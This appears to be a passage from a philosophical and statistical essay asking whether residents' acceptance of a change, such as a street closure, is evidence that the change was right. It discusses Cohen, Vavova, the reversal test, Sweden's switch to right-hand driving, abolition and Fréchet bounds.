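In the street example, whether a neutral adviser can provide this kind of warning depends on how good the adviser is, although Myers says that none can. If the adviser approves 60% of the better plans and 40% of the worse ones, an objection lowers the probability that the plan is better to 40%. That is a weaker warning than the residents' objection, which lowers it to 33%. If the adviser approves 80% of the better plans and 20% of the worse ones, an objection lowers it to 20%, which is a stronger warning.

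Voters seem to make similar allowances. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper endorsements win votes, but left-leaning papers sway fewer voters when they endorse a Democrat than neutral or right-leaning papers do. The same holds in reverse for Republicans. This is evidence about how people respond to biased sources, and doesn't show that the surprising endorsements were better founded.

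A critic who insists that b equals w must also stop counting rejection as evidence, since (1 − b)/(1 − w) is then also 1. Someone who dismisses contentment with the closure for this reason can't later cite anger at a bus lane as evidence that it was a mistake, unless b and w differ for bus lanes. It would be more consistent to say that b is only slightly higher than w and that both are close to 1.

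### Evidence that the closure is tolerable

If residents would refuse a rubbish tip because it would harm them, they would probably refuse a harmful closure too. Their acceptance of a closure then supports the claim that it is tolerable, much as Gretchen's approval did in Sunstein's cafeteria.

Suppose a widening would certainly be tolerable, but nobody knew beforehand whether the closure would be better than the widening, worse but still tolerable, or harmful, perhaps because ambulances couldn't get through. The three possibilities seemed equally likely. Residents would accept a tolerable closure with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.1.

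| What the closure is like | Probability before | Chance that residents accept it | Probability after they accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the widening | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Worse than the widening, but tolerable | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Harmful | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |

Acceptance raises the probability that the closure is tolerable from 67% to 95%. It doesn't show whether the closure is better than the widening or worse but tolerable, which remain equally likely.

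The table also shows a limit to the critic's argument. The probability that the closure is better than the widening rises from 33% to 47%, because one way for the closure to be worse has become unlikely. So a critic who admits that residents would reject a harmful closure must also accept that w is lower than b, unless everyone already knew that the closure was harmless. The objection works best when both plans are plainly tolerable and people disagree only about which is better.

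Acceptance is weak evidence even for the tolerability claim when residents can't notice the harm. They would smell a rubbish tip within a day. But if the closure pushed diesel fumes into a side street and damaged people's lungs over twenty years, residents surveyed after one year might all be content.

### Whether it matters that you would have believed otherwise

So far we have used residents' opinions as data for somebody else, but a resident may also wonder what to make of her own opinion. She thinks the closure was the better plan and realises that if the council had widened the street, she would now think the same of the widening. Philosophers disagree about whether this should make her less confident.

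G. A. Cohen had a similar experience with philosophy. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish *analytic* truths, which are true by the meanings of words alone, from *synthetic* truths, which depend on something more. W. V. Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, denied that this distinction existed. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and decided they were bad.

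But philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly sided with Quine, and Cohen could not believe this was an accident. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published in 2000, he concludes that in some sense he believes in the distinction because he went to Oxford. He finds this disturbing, since studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Only some beliefs that depend on upbringing disturb Cohen. Someone brought up to believe that the earth is round can admit that a different upbringing would have made him a flat-earther, but this needn't trouble him, because he has overwhelming grounds for his belief. Cohen contrasts him with identical twins separated at birth, one raised as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. Each knows the other's arguments and has replies to them. Neither can honestly say that her own grounds are better, so only their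 upbringing explains why they differ.

Cohen turns this into an argument. It is irrational to hold a belief over its rival without a good reason to prefer it, and people lack such a reason if they cannot justifiably think their grounds are better than the other side's. Many who hold the beliefs they grew up with can be brought to see that they are in this position, so their beliefs are irrational. Cohen finds this conclusion hard to accept and says he isn't sure the argument is sound. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that borrows Cohen's title, Boot argues that it is fallacious.

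By Cohen's standard, a resident with good injury figures for both plans is like the round-earther, while a resident who has only a year of pleasant walks is more like the twins. The second resident might reply that she understands the benefits of a closed street better than any outsider. Cohen considers and rejects this kind of reply, that each community knows the deeper case for its own view. The people of a widened town would know the benefits of their street just as well.

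The political philosopher Brian Barry put a different objection to Cohen. Two people who see the same play may disagree about how good it is because they weigh its virtues and faults differently, and Barry saw nothing irrational in this. Cohen answered that they can comfortably go on disagreeing if each thinks his own judgement is better, but that going on disagreeing becomes peculiar once they attribute the difference to background alone.

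Cohen's worry doesn't apply to many residents' attitudes, because they aren't comparing the two plans. A woman who is willing to keep the closed street doesn't contradict an imaginary counterpart who is willing to keep a wide one, since both may be right that they can live with what they have. The worry applies to her only if she believes the closure was the better plan.

### Causes that are also reasons

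Telling a resident "You only like it because you live with it" may not debunk her view of the closed street. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a man who believes that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Living on the closed street could also be a good reason for liking it if it has taught the resident how quiet the street is, but it is a poor reason if she has merely forgotten what else a street could be.

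In other cases, the cause of a belief has no bearing on whether it is true. Vavova (2016) reports in *Irrelevant Influences* that White finds such causes worrying only because they point to other problems, especially disagreement. On this view, Cohen's problem is that intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong.

White tests this by imagining that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it did have would reject the distinction. White grants that this should still undermine Cohen's belief. He thinks disagreement again explains why, because what matters is that bright, well-taught people would reject the distinction.

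Like these missing students, the people of the widened town don't exist. If White is right, a resident should take their opinion as seriously as that of real people who were equally well informed. The critic would then have to say what these townspeople would know, and whether they would think the widening better or merely put up with it.

Vavova argues that what should trouble us is evidence that we did not form a belief reliably, rather than disagreement or the fact that we would have believed otherwise. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would dissent, but learning about the brainwashing should still worry them. Evolution may also have given us certain beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they are true. If evolution had gone differently, there might be no creatures like us to hold other beliefs, but the worry would remain.

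Her main example is an imaginary experiment in which volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the evidence for it overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then she learns that hidden cues in the video led half the volunteers to a particular reading of the data, and the researchers won't say which half she was in.

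The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good evidence can count it as luck that his upbringing inclined him to the right view. Vavova thinks the volunteer cannot say this, because she would be using her belief that pet therapy works to show that nobody had tampered with her judgement, and that belief is what is in doubt. The experimenter can dismiss the same worry about herself because she has no evidence that anyone manipulated her. An error is merely possible in her case, whereas the volunteer has a 50% chance of one.

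Vavova therefore proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they can independently show that they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once, so the rule would lead to general scepticism.

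Under Vavova's rule, a critic of the street closure needs evidence that residents' judgement is actually unreliable. Saying "You might have accepted anything" isn't enough, because it raises only a possibility. The San Francisco study, in which opinion of a water-bottle ban improved within days, is the kind of evidence the critic needs, but even it shows only that some people's views shifted. Vavova offers no general formula for how far to revise a belief in response to such evidence, though estimates of b and w would provide one.

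She thinks Cohen probably should lose confidence. Both before and after his studies, he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact about the distinction, one group of graduates is wrong about it, and his only reason to think it is the other group is his own view of the distinction. So the fact that he would have believed otherwise matters as part of the evidence that his training may have misled him.

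Cohen could have kept his belief if Quine had been charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer dull, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly. Vavova would let Cohen rely on this difference even if he had learned about such effects in a psychology class that only Oxford offered. Likewise, a resident may rely on a careful injury study that the council would never have commissioned after a widening, so long as the study's quality doesn't depend on whether she likes the closure.

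There may also be cases in between. Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that irrelevant influences on a belief can matter in ways other than defeating it. A resident who learns that people often come to accept new street layouts might reasonably keep her opinion but want to check the figures again before the next election.

### Reliable opinions that add nothing

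Vavova asks whether a resident should keep her belief. The council wants to know whether that belief supports its case, and the answers can differ. Suppose the council chooses the better plan seven times in ten, and residents always come to believe that whichever plan it chose was better. Then the residents are also right seven times in ten, and a resident who knows this can reasonably be 70% confident that the closure was better.

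Their agreement is still no evidence that the council chose well, because they would also have agreed in the three cases where it chose badly. Once the council has closed the street, b and w are both 1. The 70% comes entirely from the council's record, so anyone who knew that record could have worked it out without a survey.

This kind of correction is easier to make for other people's opinions than for one's own. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a cargo pilot who is 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She studies the gauges, reasons well, and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a condition in which pilots do no better than chance at judging such evidence. She does not in fact have hypoxia, but she has every reason to trust ground control.

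Many philosophers think her confidence should go back to about 50%, though others disagree. But under standard Bayesian updating she should stay confident, because it relies on her judgement before take-off, when she would have said that the state of her brain during the flight had no bearing on what those gauge readings implied about the fuel. If she had been relying on a thermometer or a friend, she could have updated on the report together with what she knew about the source's reliability. The paper argues that she cannot coherently do this with her own reasoning while she is uncertain what it is rational to conclude.

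A resident who has studied the injury figures and then learns that people rationalize whatever their council builds is in a position like the pilot's. The council is in a different position because it can assess the survey as it would any other instrument, by asking how often it would have given the same result after a bad closure.

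## Choosing the opposite change and making the comparison fair

To run a symmetry test, we must first decide what counts as the opposite change. The critic of the street closure chose a widening, but the council could also have left the street alone, closed it and later reopened it, or adopted a rival reform such as a bus lane. The invented figures below show how many residents would accept each of these alternatives after living with it for a year, compared with the 70% who accept the closure.

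| Alternative | Residents who would accept it | Claim that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never closing the street | 85% | Closing was better than doing nothing |
| Closing it, then reopening it | 40% | Keeping the closure is better than undoing it |
| Widening it for cars | 70% | Closing was better than widening |
| Adding a bus lane | 60% | Closing was better than a bus lane |

Only the widening is accepted by as many residents as the closure. Fewer residents accept the closure than doing nothing, and more accept it than reopening the street or a bus lane. Far fewer would accept reopening the street than never closing it, even though both result in the same road, because by the time it reopens they have known the quiet street and sat through two rounds of roadworks.

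The right alternative depends on what the council claims. If it says that closing the street was better than leaving it alone, the critic's point about widening doesn't address that claim. Either side can also choose an alternative that suits its case, such as something popular for the critic or a rubbish tip for the supporter. It would be fairer to agree on the alternative before looking at any survey, and to prefer one that the council seriously considered.

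Whether a change is "the same distance the other way" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Closing the street and widening it are opposites in how much room they give to cars, but both cost money and bring months of noise, so a resident who hates roadworks can object to both without contradicting herself. Bostrom and Ord similarly point out that raising and lowering the intelligence of someone of average welfare are opposite changes in intelligence, but either would make society less equal.

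### The reversal test and the double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord use opposite changes for a different purpose, which is to detect status quo bias in people's judgements of a proposal. Their main example is a safe and affordable genetic treatment that would raise human intelligence. Some critics fear that cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent worse weapons. The *reversal test* examines such opposition in four steps:

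1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as intelligence, that people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction, by safely lowering intelligence, would have good consequences.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they are treating the present level as a *local optimum*, a point from which a small step either way makes things worse.
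4. Ask them why the present level should be a local optimum. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity like intelligence can take many values, very few of which are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. The argument is weaker for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum, and when there are only a few options. If a street can have no lanes, two lanes or four, thinking that two is best does not suggest bias. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

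Bostrom and Ord don't expect every defence of the present to fail the reversal test. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass the test in another way. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits, so he would welcome a change in the opposite direction.

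The *double reversal test* adds a story in which a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should obviously use the therapy. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. Pouring in more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Letting intelligence rise has the same result as using the therapy in a world that was never poisoned. They argue that if the rise is good in the story, it would be good in the ordinary world too.

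The story separates two meanings of "keeping things as they are". When the poison arrives, people have to intervene to keep intelligence at its present level. When the poison disappears, they can avoid intervening only by letting intelligence rise. Someone who finds both decisions obvious ends up accepting higher intelligence.

Both of these tests concern opinions about changes that haven't happened yet, and the suspicious pattern is that people reject a change in either direction. Even in the double reversal test, nobody in the story has lived with higher intelligence when they decide against more poison. A symmetry test concerns opinions after people have lived with a change, and the critic's worry is that they would accept either direction.

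Status quo bias could lead a town's residents to oppose both closing a road and widening it, then accept whichever change they got. The reversal test would give the council a reason to discount the early opposition. But the council couldn't then present the later acceptance as proof that it was right, since the same bias might explain that too.

### Good reasons to keep what exists

People can also have good reasons to favour the present, such as the difficulty of changing. Bostrom and Ord accept that the metric system is better than American units and that switching might still not be worthwhile for the United States. They think this reason fails for intelligence, because people would have to adjust only once and the benefits would last. The double reversal test also takes this difficulty into account, since people who decide against more poison accept whatever adjustments higher intelligence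 requires.

In a symmetry test, the disruption caused by changing can make people accept an arrangement they think is worse. Say a resident values the open street at 100 and the closed street at 95, and the disruption from any change takes away 10. Before the closure she opposes it. Afterwards she still thinks the open street is better, but she opposes reopening it because that would leave her with 90 and she now has 95. Her answer to the survey question about reopening the street without disruption would show that she is resigned to the closure.

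In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015) goes further and argues that preferring something because it is the status quo can be fully rational. Some of his reasons are practical. He has only ever owned Apple computers and is happy with them, so he would rather not risk switching to a PC. He cycles the same route each time because working out a better one takes effort.

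His main reason comes from G. A. Cohen, who argued that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job still has reason to regret the exchange, however good the new children are. Similarly, an opponent of raising intelligence might say that a change in either direction would destroy something valuable in our present ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh this loss.

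If Nebel is right, people could reasonably prefer whichever street they ended up with, closed or wide. A Saturday market might grow up on the closed street, and a busy row of workshops along the wide one. The critic would be wrong to call either group of residents irrational. But their attachment, like the young mother's love for her child, would come only after the decision, so it wouldn't show which street the council should have built.

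### What should match besides the changes themselves

Once the two sides have agreed on an alternative, they still have to compare it with the closure under similar conditions. At least six conditions can affect the result:

- Time in force. Drivers may still be learning new routes a month after a closure, so a survey at that point shouldn't be set against a survey taken ten years after a widening.
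- Publicity. A council can advertise one plan heavily and barely mention the other.
- The authority behind each plan. Residents may follow a popular mayor or trust a plan because doctors recommended it.
- Ease of reversal. Workers can remove bollards in an afternoon, but they can't easily restore houses they demolished for a wider road. People who see no way back may resign themselves to what they have.
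- Who answers. If one survey covers people who live on the street and the other covers drivers who pass through, the results aren't comparable. The people who disliked a plan most may also have moved away before the survey.
- Freedom to object. Opponents of both plans should be able to hold meetings, publish complaints and answer a survey without fear.

Some of these differences are part of the plans themselves. If widening the street requires demolition, a version that workers could undo in an afternoon is a different plan. Researchers can match the publicity and the survey, but they should report a difference in permanence rather than invent a version of the plan without it.

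People must be free to object to either change, and equally free in both cases. If a council silenced the opponents of both plans, it would treat both groups equally, but neither acceptance figure would be useful as evidence.

### When one plan needed a campaign

Imagine two similar towns with 1,000 residents each. One closes its main street with bollards and a notice, and a year later 700 residents accept the closure. The other widens its street, and 700 residents accept that too, but only after a year of leaflets, advertisements and home visits. The campaign reached 800 residents the council had picked at random. Of those, 600 (75%) accept the widening, compared with 100 (50%) of the other 200.

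Since the council picked the 800 at random, the other 200 give a good estimate of what would have happened without a campaign. About 50% of the town would have accepted the widening, or perhaps fewer if neighbours passed on what they had read in the leaflets. The campaign therefore added at least 20 percentage points to acceptance across the town.

We don't know how much a similar campaign would have raised acceptance of the closure. The widening campaign won over half of the people it reached who would otherwise have refused. If a closure campaign did equally well, acceptance would rise from 70% to 82%, but if the remaining opponents were too stubborn to persuade, acceptance would stay at 70%.

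| Conditions | Closure | Widening |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 70%, no campaign | 70%, heavy campaign |
| Neither plan has a campaign | 70% | 50% |
| Both plans have a campaign | 70% to 82% | 70% |

The matching 70% figures therefore don't show that residents would accept the two plans equally under the same conditions, as the critic claims. The closure is clearly more accepted without campaigns, and with them it might be ahead or the two might be equal. Even a clear lead wouldn't prove that the closure is better, because residents may be judging it by who proposed it.

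How strongly 70% acceptance supports the widening depends on how the campaign worked. Suppose that without a campaign, a better plan has a 0.8 probability of reaching 70% acceptance and a worse plan has a 0.4 probability. Reaching 70% then raises the probability that the plan is the better one from 50% to 67%. Catchy slogans might help good and bad plans alike, raising the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.85, and then reaching 70% would raise the probability only to 53%. But a campaign that gave residents accurate injury figures might help good plans and hurt bad ones. If the probabilities became 0.9 and 0.3, reaching 70% would raise the probability to 75%. So a heavy campaign can make acceptance stronger evidence if it helps people judge the plan.

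### Sweden's switch to driving on the right

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. In a referendum twelve years earlier, 83% of voters had wanted to stay on the left. The American highway official David Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, reported that nearly two months after the switch, 57% of the public favoured it and 20% opposed it. He added, "Perhaps this is only acceptance of the inevitable."

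These figures don't isolate the effect of making the switch. The referendum was non-binding, and MDWiki's *1955 Swedish driving side referendum* gives the turnout as 53.2%, so only about 44% of eligible voters voted to stay on the left. Opinion also had twelve years to change before the later poll. About 5% of the switch's roughly $120 million cost went on information and training, and nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind pedestrians of the new rules.

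The early poll may also have been taken at a good time for the new system. Fatal accidents were well below average in the first two months, while speed limits were temporarily lower. Popular Science reports that road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967 and then slowly rose again, though deaths per 100,000 cars continued to fall. In Stockholm the authorities introduced new one-way streets and parking rules at about the same time, and Baldwin thought it might be impossible to separate their effects on traffic from those of the switch. People there who said they liked the change may have been thinking of some of these improvements.

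One possible opposite of Sweden's switch to driving on the right is its mirror image, in which Sweden had always driven on the right while its neighbours drove on the left, and then switched to the left to match them. Most Swedish cars would also need their steering wheels on the right, because the real ones already had them on the left, which suits driving on the right. Swedes might have accepted this switch as readily as the real one.

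If so, their equal acceptance could be accurate, since neither side of the road seems better in itself. Nebel imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right at no cost. The genie would provide new signs, and drivers would wake up remembering how to drive on that side. Nebel says many people would see no reason for Parliament to prefer the left just because Britain already uses it.

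Equal acceptance can therefore mean that the two options were equally good and people judged them well, or that people would have accepted anything. One way to tell is to add a clearly worse option. Suppose the government had let each Swedish town choose its own side of the road. If Swedes would have rejected that after a month of crashes, their acceptance of driving on either side would be some evidence that the two conventions are about equally good.

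The government faced a different choice, between switching and staying on the left while its neighbours drove on the right. Baldwin cites forecasts that vehicles crossing the border would increase from 1.5 million in 1955 to between 15 and 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were growing faster than the number of crossings, and officials blamed the different traffic rules. Swedes might well have gone on accepting driving on the left, as they had for decades, but these forecasts and accident records would still have been reasons to switch.

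### Abolition and the people who were not asked

Slavery is a harder case, because equal acceptance would be disturbing. Most Christians in the early eighteenth century accepted slavery as a fact of life, according to Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade*. The evangelist George Whitefield deplored the cruelty of slave owners in the American South but owned more than fifty slaves himself. John Newton, a devout slave-ship captain, had no scruples about slavery at the time. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes how he came to look back on it with horror after abolitionists began to challenge the trade.

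Today almost everyone accepts abolition. A sceptic might say that free people accept whichever system they grow up with, so their acceptance of abolition is no better evidence than their ancestors' acceptance of slavery was.

Some historical evidence supports the sceptic. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that no moral campaign against slavery had lasting success until the British movement of the 1700s. If abolition had been inevitable, we might expect several successful movements to have arisen independently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown connects the British campaign of the late 1780s with the American Revolution and its aftermath. If events had gone differently, many free people might still accept slavery.

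But the sceptic's comparison leaves out the people whom slavery harmed most. Imagine a county with 600 free people and 400 enslaved people. If 540 of the free people accept slavery, a survey of only the free people would show 90% acceptance. If none of the enslaved people accept it, including them would lower the figure to 54%.

That is still a majority, so even after adding the missing answers, we need to decide how much an objection counts when it comes from someone who bears the whole burden of an arrangement. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) offers a way to approach this in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. She asks how we can tell whether a change in a society's norms is moral progress without assuming that our present norms are right. She proposes examining how the change came about. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, we have some reason to think the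 new norms are better.

In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview by the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson explains that moral principles should be ones everybody could agree to live by. By this standard, the refusal of the 400 enslaved people matters even though they are a minority. Powerful people are poor judges of what others can accept, because they benefit from the rules and can force others to comply. Anderson compares correcting this bias to blinding a drug trial. The correction doesn't guarantee a true result, but it gives us more reason to trust the result.

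Slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were content, and better off than poor workers in the North. Anderson replies that a steady stream of people escaped to the North, while no such stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. These escapes are much better evidence than any survey a slaveholder might have run. Enslaved people could be punished for complaining, so their silence would have shown very little. Those who fled or broke their owners' tools took a serious risk to show that they did not accept slavery.

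Resistance also made it harder for powerful people to ignore the question. Anderson uses the word "contention" for complaints, protests and other actions that disrupt the rules people are objecting to. Argument alone often left biases in place, even among abolitionists. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted equal rights for women immediately, but he proposed to free slaves over decades so that their owners would not be ruined. Anderson thinks this difference reveals a bias against the slaves, since Condorcet admitted that their rights were being violated.

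Her other method of moral learning is the "experiment in living", in which a society tries a rule and finds out whether people can live with it. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) studies the systems of paid work that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. By contesting the terms of this work, freed people helped shape society's understanding of what freedom required. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results.

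On this account, acceptance of abolition is stronger evidence than acceptance of slavery, even if the same share of free people would report each. Acceptance of slavery depended on ignoring the people who knew most about it, whereas acceptance of abolition has survived much more open criticism. Open discussion alone didn't bring about that acceptance, though. In the United States, abolition took a war, and freed people still faced violence and exclusion afterwards.

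The sceptic can reply that any winning side can call its own route the fair one. If slaveholders had won, their descendants might say that abolitionists were the biased ones, because they had never run a plantation and were carried away by sentiment. They might add that their own society had learned from the failure of abolition.

This danger is real, but Anderson's standard doesn't simply favour whoever won. It counts against Condorcet, who was on the winning side, and against the gradual emancipation that most Latin American countries adopted. She also uses it to criticise the present American criminal justice system. To address the sceptic's worry, the two sides could agree on the conditions of a fair test before they know which side those conditions will favour. For example, they could agree that everyone living under a rule must be free to speak and to leave. Slaveholders who sincerely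 believed that their slaves were content should have expected to pass such a test.

A slaveholder could still refuse on the grounds that the wishes of enslaved people don't matter. Anderson can't answer him without relying on a moral premise, since he rejects the idea that rules must be acceptable to everyone. Her evidence about escapes refutes the factual claim that enslaved people were content, but not the view that slavery was justified even though they were miserable. Answering that view requires an argument for why their suffering and freedom matter, which a comparison of acceptance rates can't provide.

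## Estimating how many people would accept either change

Even when the council and the critic agree on a fair comparison, they can survey only one of the two streets. Medical researchers have the same difficulty, since they can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Statisticians deal with this by giving each person two *potential outcomes*, one for each thing that might have happened, and treating the one they can't observe as missing.

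For a resident, the first potential outcome is whether she would accept the closure if the council closed the street. The second is whether she would accept the widening if the council widened it. There are four possible combinations:

| Type of resident | Accepts the closure, if the street is closed | Accepts the widening, if the street is widened |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts either | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts only the closure | Yes | No |
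| Accepts only the widening | No | Yes |
| Accepts neither | No | No |

An *either-way accepter* is a resident who would accept either change. If the council closes the street and a resident accepts it, we can't tell from her answer whether she is an either-way accepter or would have accepted only the closure.

The critic's objection can be about totals or about people, and one version can be true when the other is false. "The same share would have accepted a widening" compares two totals, whereas "they would have accepted anything" means that most residents would have accepted either change.

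### What the two totals allow

Suppose the council somehow learns that 70% of residents would accept a closure and 60% would accept a widening. Let *e* be the share who would accept either. The other shares follow from it:

- Everyone who would accept the closure accepts either plan or only the closure, so the "only closure" share is 70% − e.
- In the same way, the "only widening" share is 60% − e.
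- The remaining residents accept neither. Their share is 100% − e − (70% − e) − (60% − e), which comes to e − 30%.

Because no share can be negative, e must be at least 30% (from the last line) and at most 60% (from the second). Counting acceptances gives the same lower limit. A group of 100 residents would give 130 acceptances between them, so at least 30 of them must give two each.

| Type of resident | If nobody accepts neither | If the two answers are unrelated | If nobody accepts only the widening |
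|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts either | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Accepts only the closure | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Accepts only the widening | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Accepts neither | 0% | 12% | 30% |

The "only closure" group is 10 points larger than the "only widening" group in every column, because e cancels out when we subtract one from the other. So we can work out the closure's lead from the two totals, but not how many people would accept only one plan. In the first column, 70% of the town would accept only one, and they are split fairly evenly between the two plans. In the last column, only 10% would, and all of them favour the closure.

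For any two totals *p* and *q*, the either-way share lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. These limits are known as Fréchet bounds. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) applies them to medical trials, where the four types are patients who recover with or without the treatment, patients it helps, patients it hurts, and patients who never recover. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) proves that limits of this kind are reached only when one of the four types is empty, as in the first and last columns.

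A bigger survey wouldn't narrow the range, because the range would be the same even if the council knew both totals exactly. For individuals, Zhang and Richardson show that if the recovery rates with and without a treatment both lie between 5% and 95%, even an enormous randomised trial leaves three possibilities open for a given patient: the treatment helps, hurts or makes no difference. A prediction that excludes any of these can't be guaranteed to be right 95% of the time.

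The totals are more informative when they are extreme. If 98% of residents would accept the closure and 98% would accept the widening, at least 96% would accept either one, so a critic could fairly say that nearly everyone would.

Equal totals in the middle of the scale are much weaker evidence that residents would accept either plan. If 70% would accept each plan, the share who would accept either one could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. At the lower end, 60% of residents would accept only one plan, and the totals are equal because half of them favor the closure and half the widening. If 50% would accept each plan, the two groups might not overlap at all.

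*Different defaults affect different groups differently* reports a Dutch survey experiment in which people made a choice about their pension contributions, with different options preselected. Preselecting a three-year suspension of contributions raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, and preselecting a doubling had an effect of similar size. But the two defaults influenced different groups. The suspension default had most influence on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default influenced patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people. These were choices on a questionnaire, so we can't tell from them whether anyone would have been content with the result a year later.

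Knowing what share of people would accept either change wouldn't settle whether acceptance after a change is evidence for it. The critic would still have to show that acceptance doesn't depend on which plan is better.

### Narrowing the range

To get closer to the true share, the council needs to know roughly how the two answers are related. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) describes two extremes. When two interventions differ only in dose or delivery, such as a short and a long version of the same course, people who do well with one probably do well with the other. When the interventions suit different kinds of people, those who do better with one may do worse with the other.

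A congestion charge of £5 and one of £7 differ only in amount. Nearly everyone who would accept the less popular charge would probably accept the other too, so the either-way share should be near the top of its range. A closure and a widening benefit different people, which suggests a share nearer the bottom. But differences in temperament raise the share, because some residents are easygoing about whatever the council does and others resent all of it.

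The middle column of the table assumes that the two answers are unrelated, so the either-way share is 70% of 60%, or 42%. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) treats this kind of independence as one of several possible assumptions between the extremes. It makes the calculation easy, but there is no particular reason to believe it holds for a mixture of drivers, walkers and people who habitually complain.

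The council can do better by using what it knows about residents. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) explains that calculating the limits separately for people with different traits, and then averaging, gives a tighter result. Suppose the town divides into two halves of equal size. The overall totals are 70% and 60% in each of these cases:

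| How the halves differ | First half: closure, widening | Second half: closure, widening | Either-way share in the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 70%, 60% | 70%, 60% | 30% to 60% |
| Drivers and non-drivers | 45%, 95% | 95%, 25% | 30% to 35% |
| Easygoing people and sceptics | 90%, 90% | 50%, 30% | 40% to 60% |

In the second case, between 40% and 45% of drivers and between 20% and 25% of non-drivers would accept either plan. Averaging gives 30% to 35%, so the council can reject the idea that most of the town would accept either plan. In the third case, the same method raises the minimum to 40%, which helps the critic. Dividing the town by a trait unrelated to streets, such as birth month, would not change the range.

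### What economists do with people who follow the default

Economists have worked on a closely related problem. They usually infer people's preferences from their choices, but many people choose whichever option is preselected. The either-way accepter poses the same problem, because she would keep the street closed if the council closed it and wide if the council widened it.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes respecting people's choices where those choices are consistent and accepting ambiguity where they conflict. It defines an *ancillary condition* as a feature of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner would not treat as relevant to which option is better, such as one option being labelled the status quo. On its strict criterion, option X ranks above option Y for a person only if she never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the ancillary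 conditions.

This criterion doesn't rank the two streets for someone who would choose the closure in a closed town and the widening in a widened one. Bernheim and Rangel count both as optimal, in their sense of the term, and don't try to discover which one she "really" prefers. They allow an analyst to exclude some choices as poor guides, for instance because the person was confused or manipulated, but they want the analyst to state and defend the exclusion. A council might exclude the answers of residents who misremember the old street, and the remaining answers might then agree.

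A year of living with a street may not be an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if a planner chose for the person. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks the car, so it belongs to the car. The moment at which a person decides refers to her own act of choosing, so it is an ancillary condition. By this test, the label "already in place" looks like an ancillary condition too, but the friends a resident has made at the new pavement café look more like part of what the closed street offers her.

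Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to learn more from the same kind of data. They divide people into *consistent choosers*, who would pick the same option whichever one was the default, and people whose choice depends on the default. Nobody can observe directly who is consistent, because each person faces only one default. Goldin and Reck show that four assumptions are enough to work out how many consistent choosers there are and what they prefer:

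1. What a person prefers doesn't depend on which option is the default.
2. Which default a person faces is unrelated to how she would choose, as it would be under random assignment.
3. Someone who would choose the same option under either default really prefers it.
4. The default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody chooses an option only when it is *not* the default.

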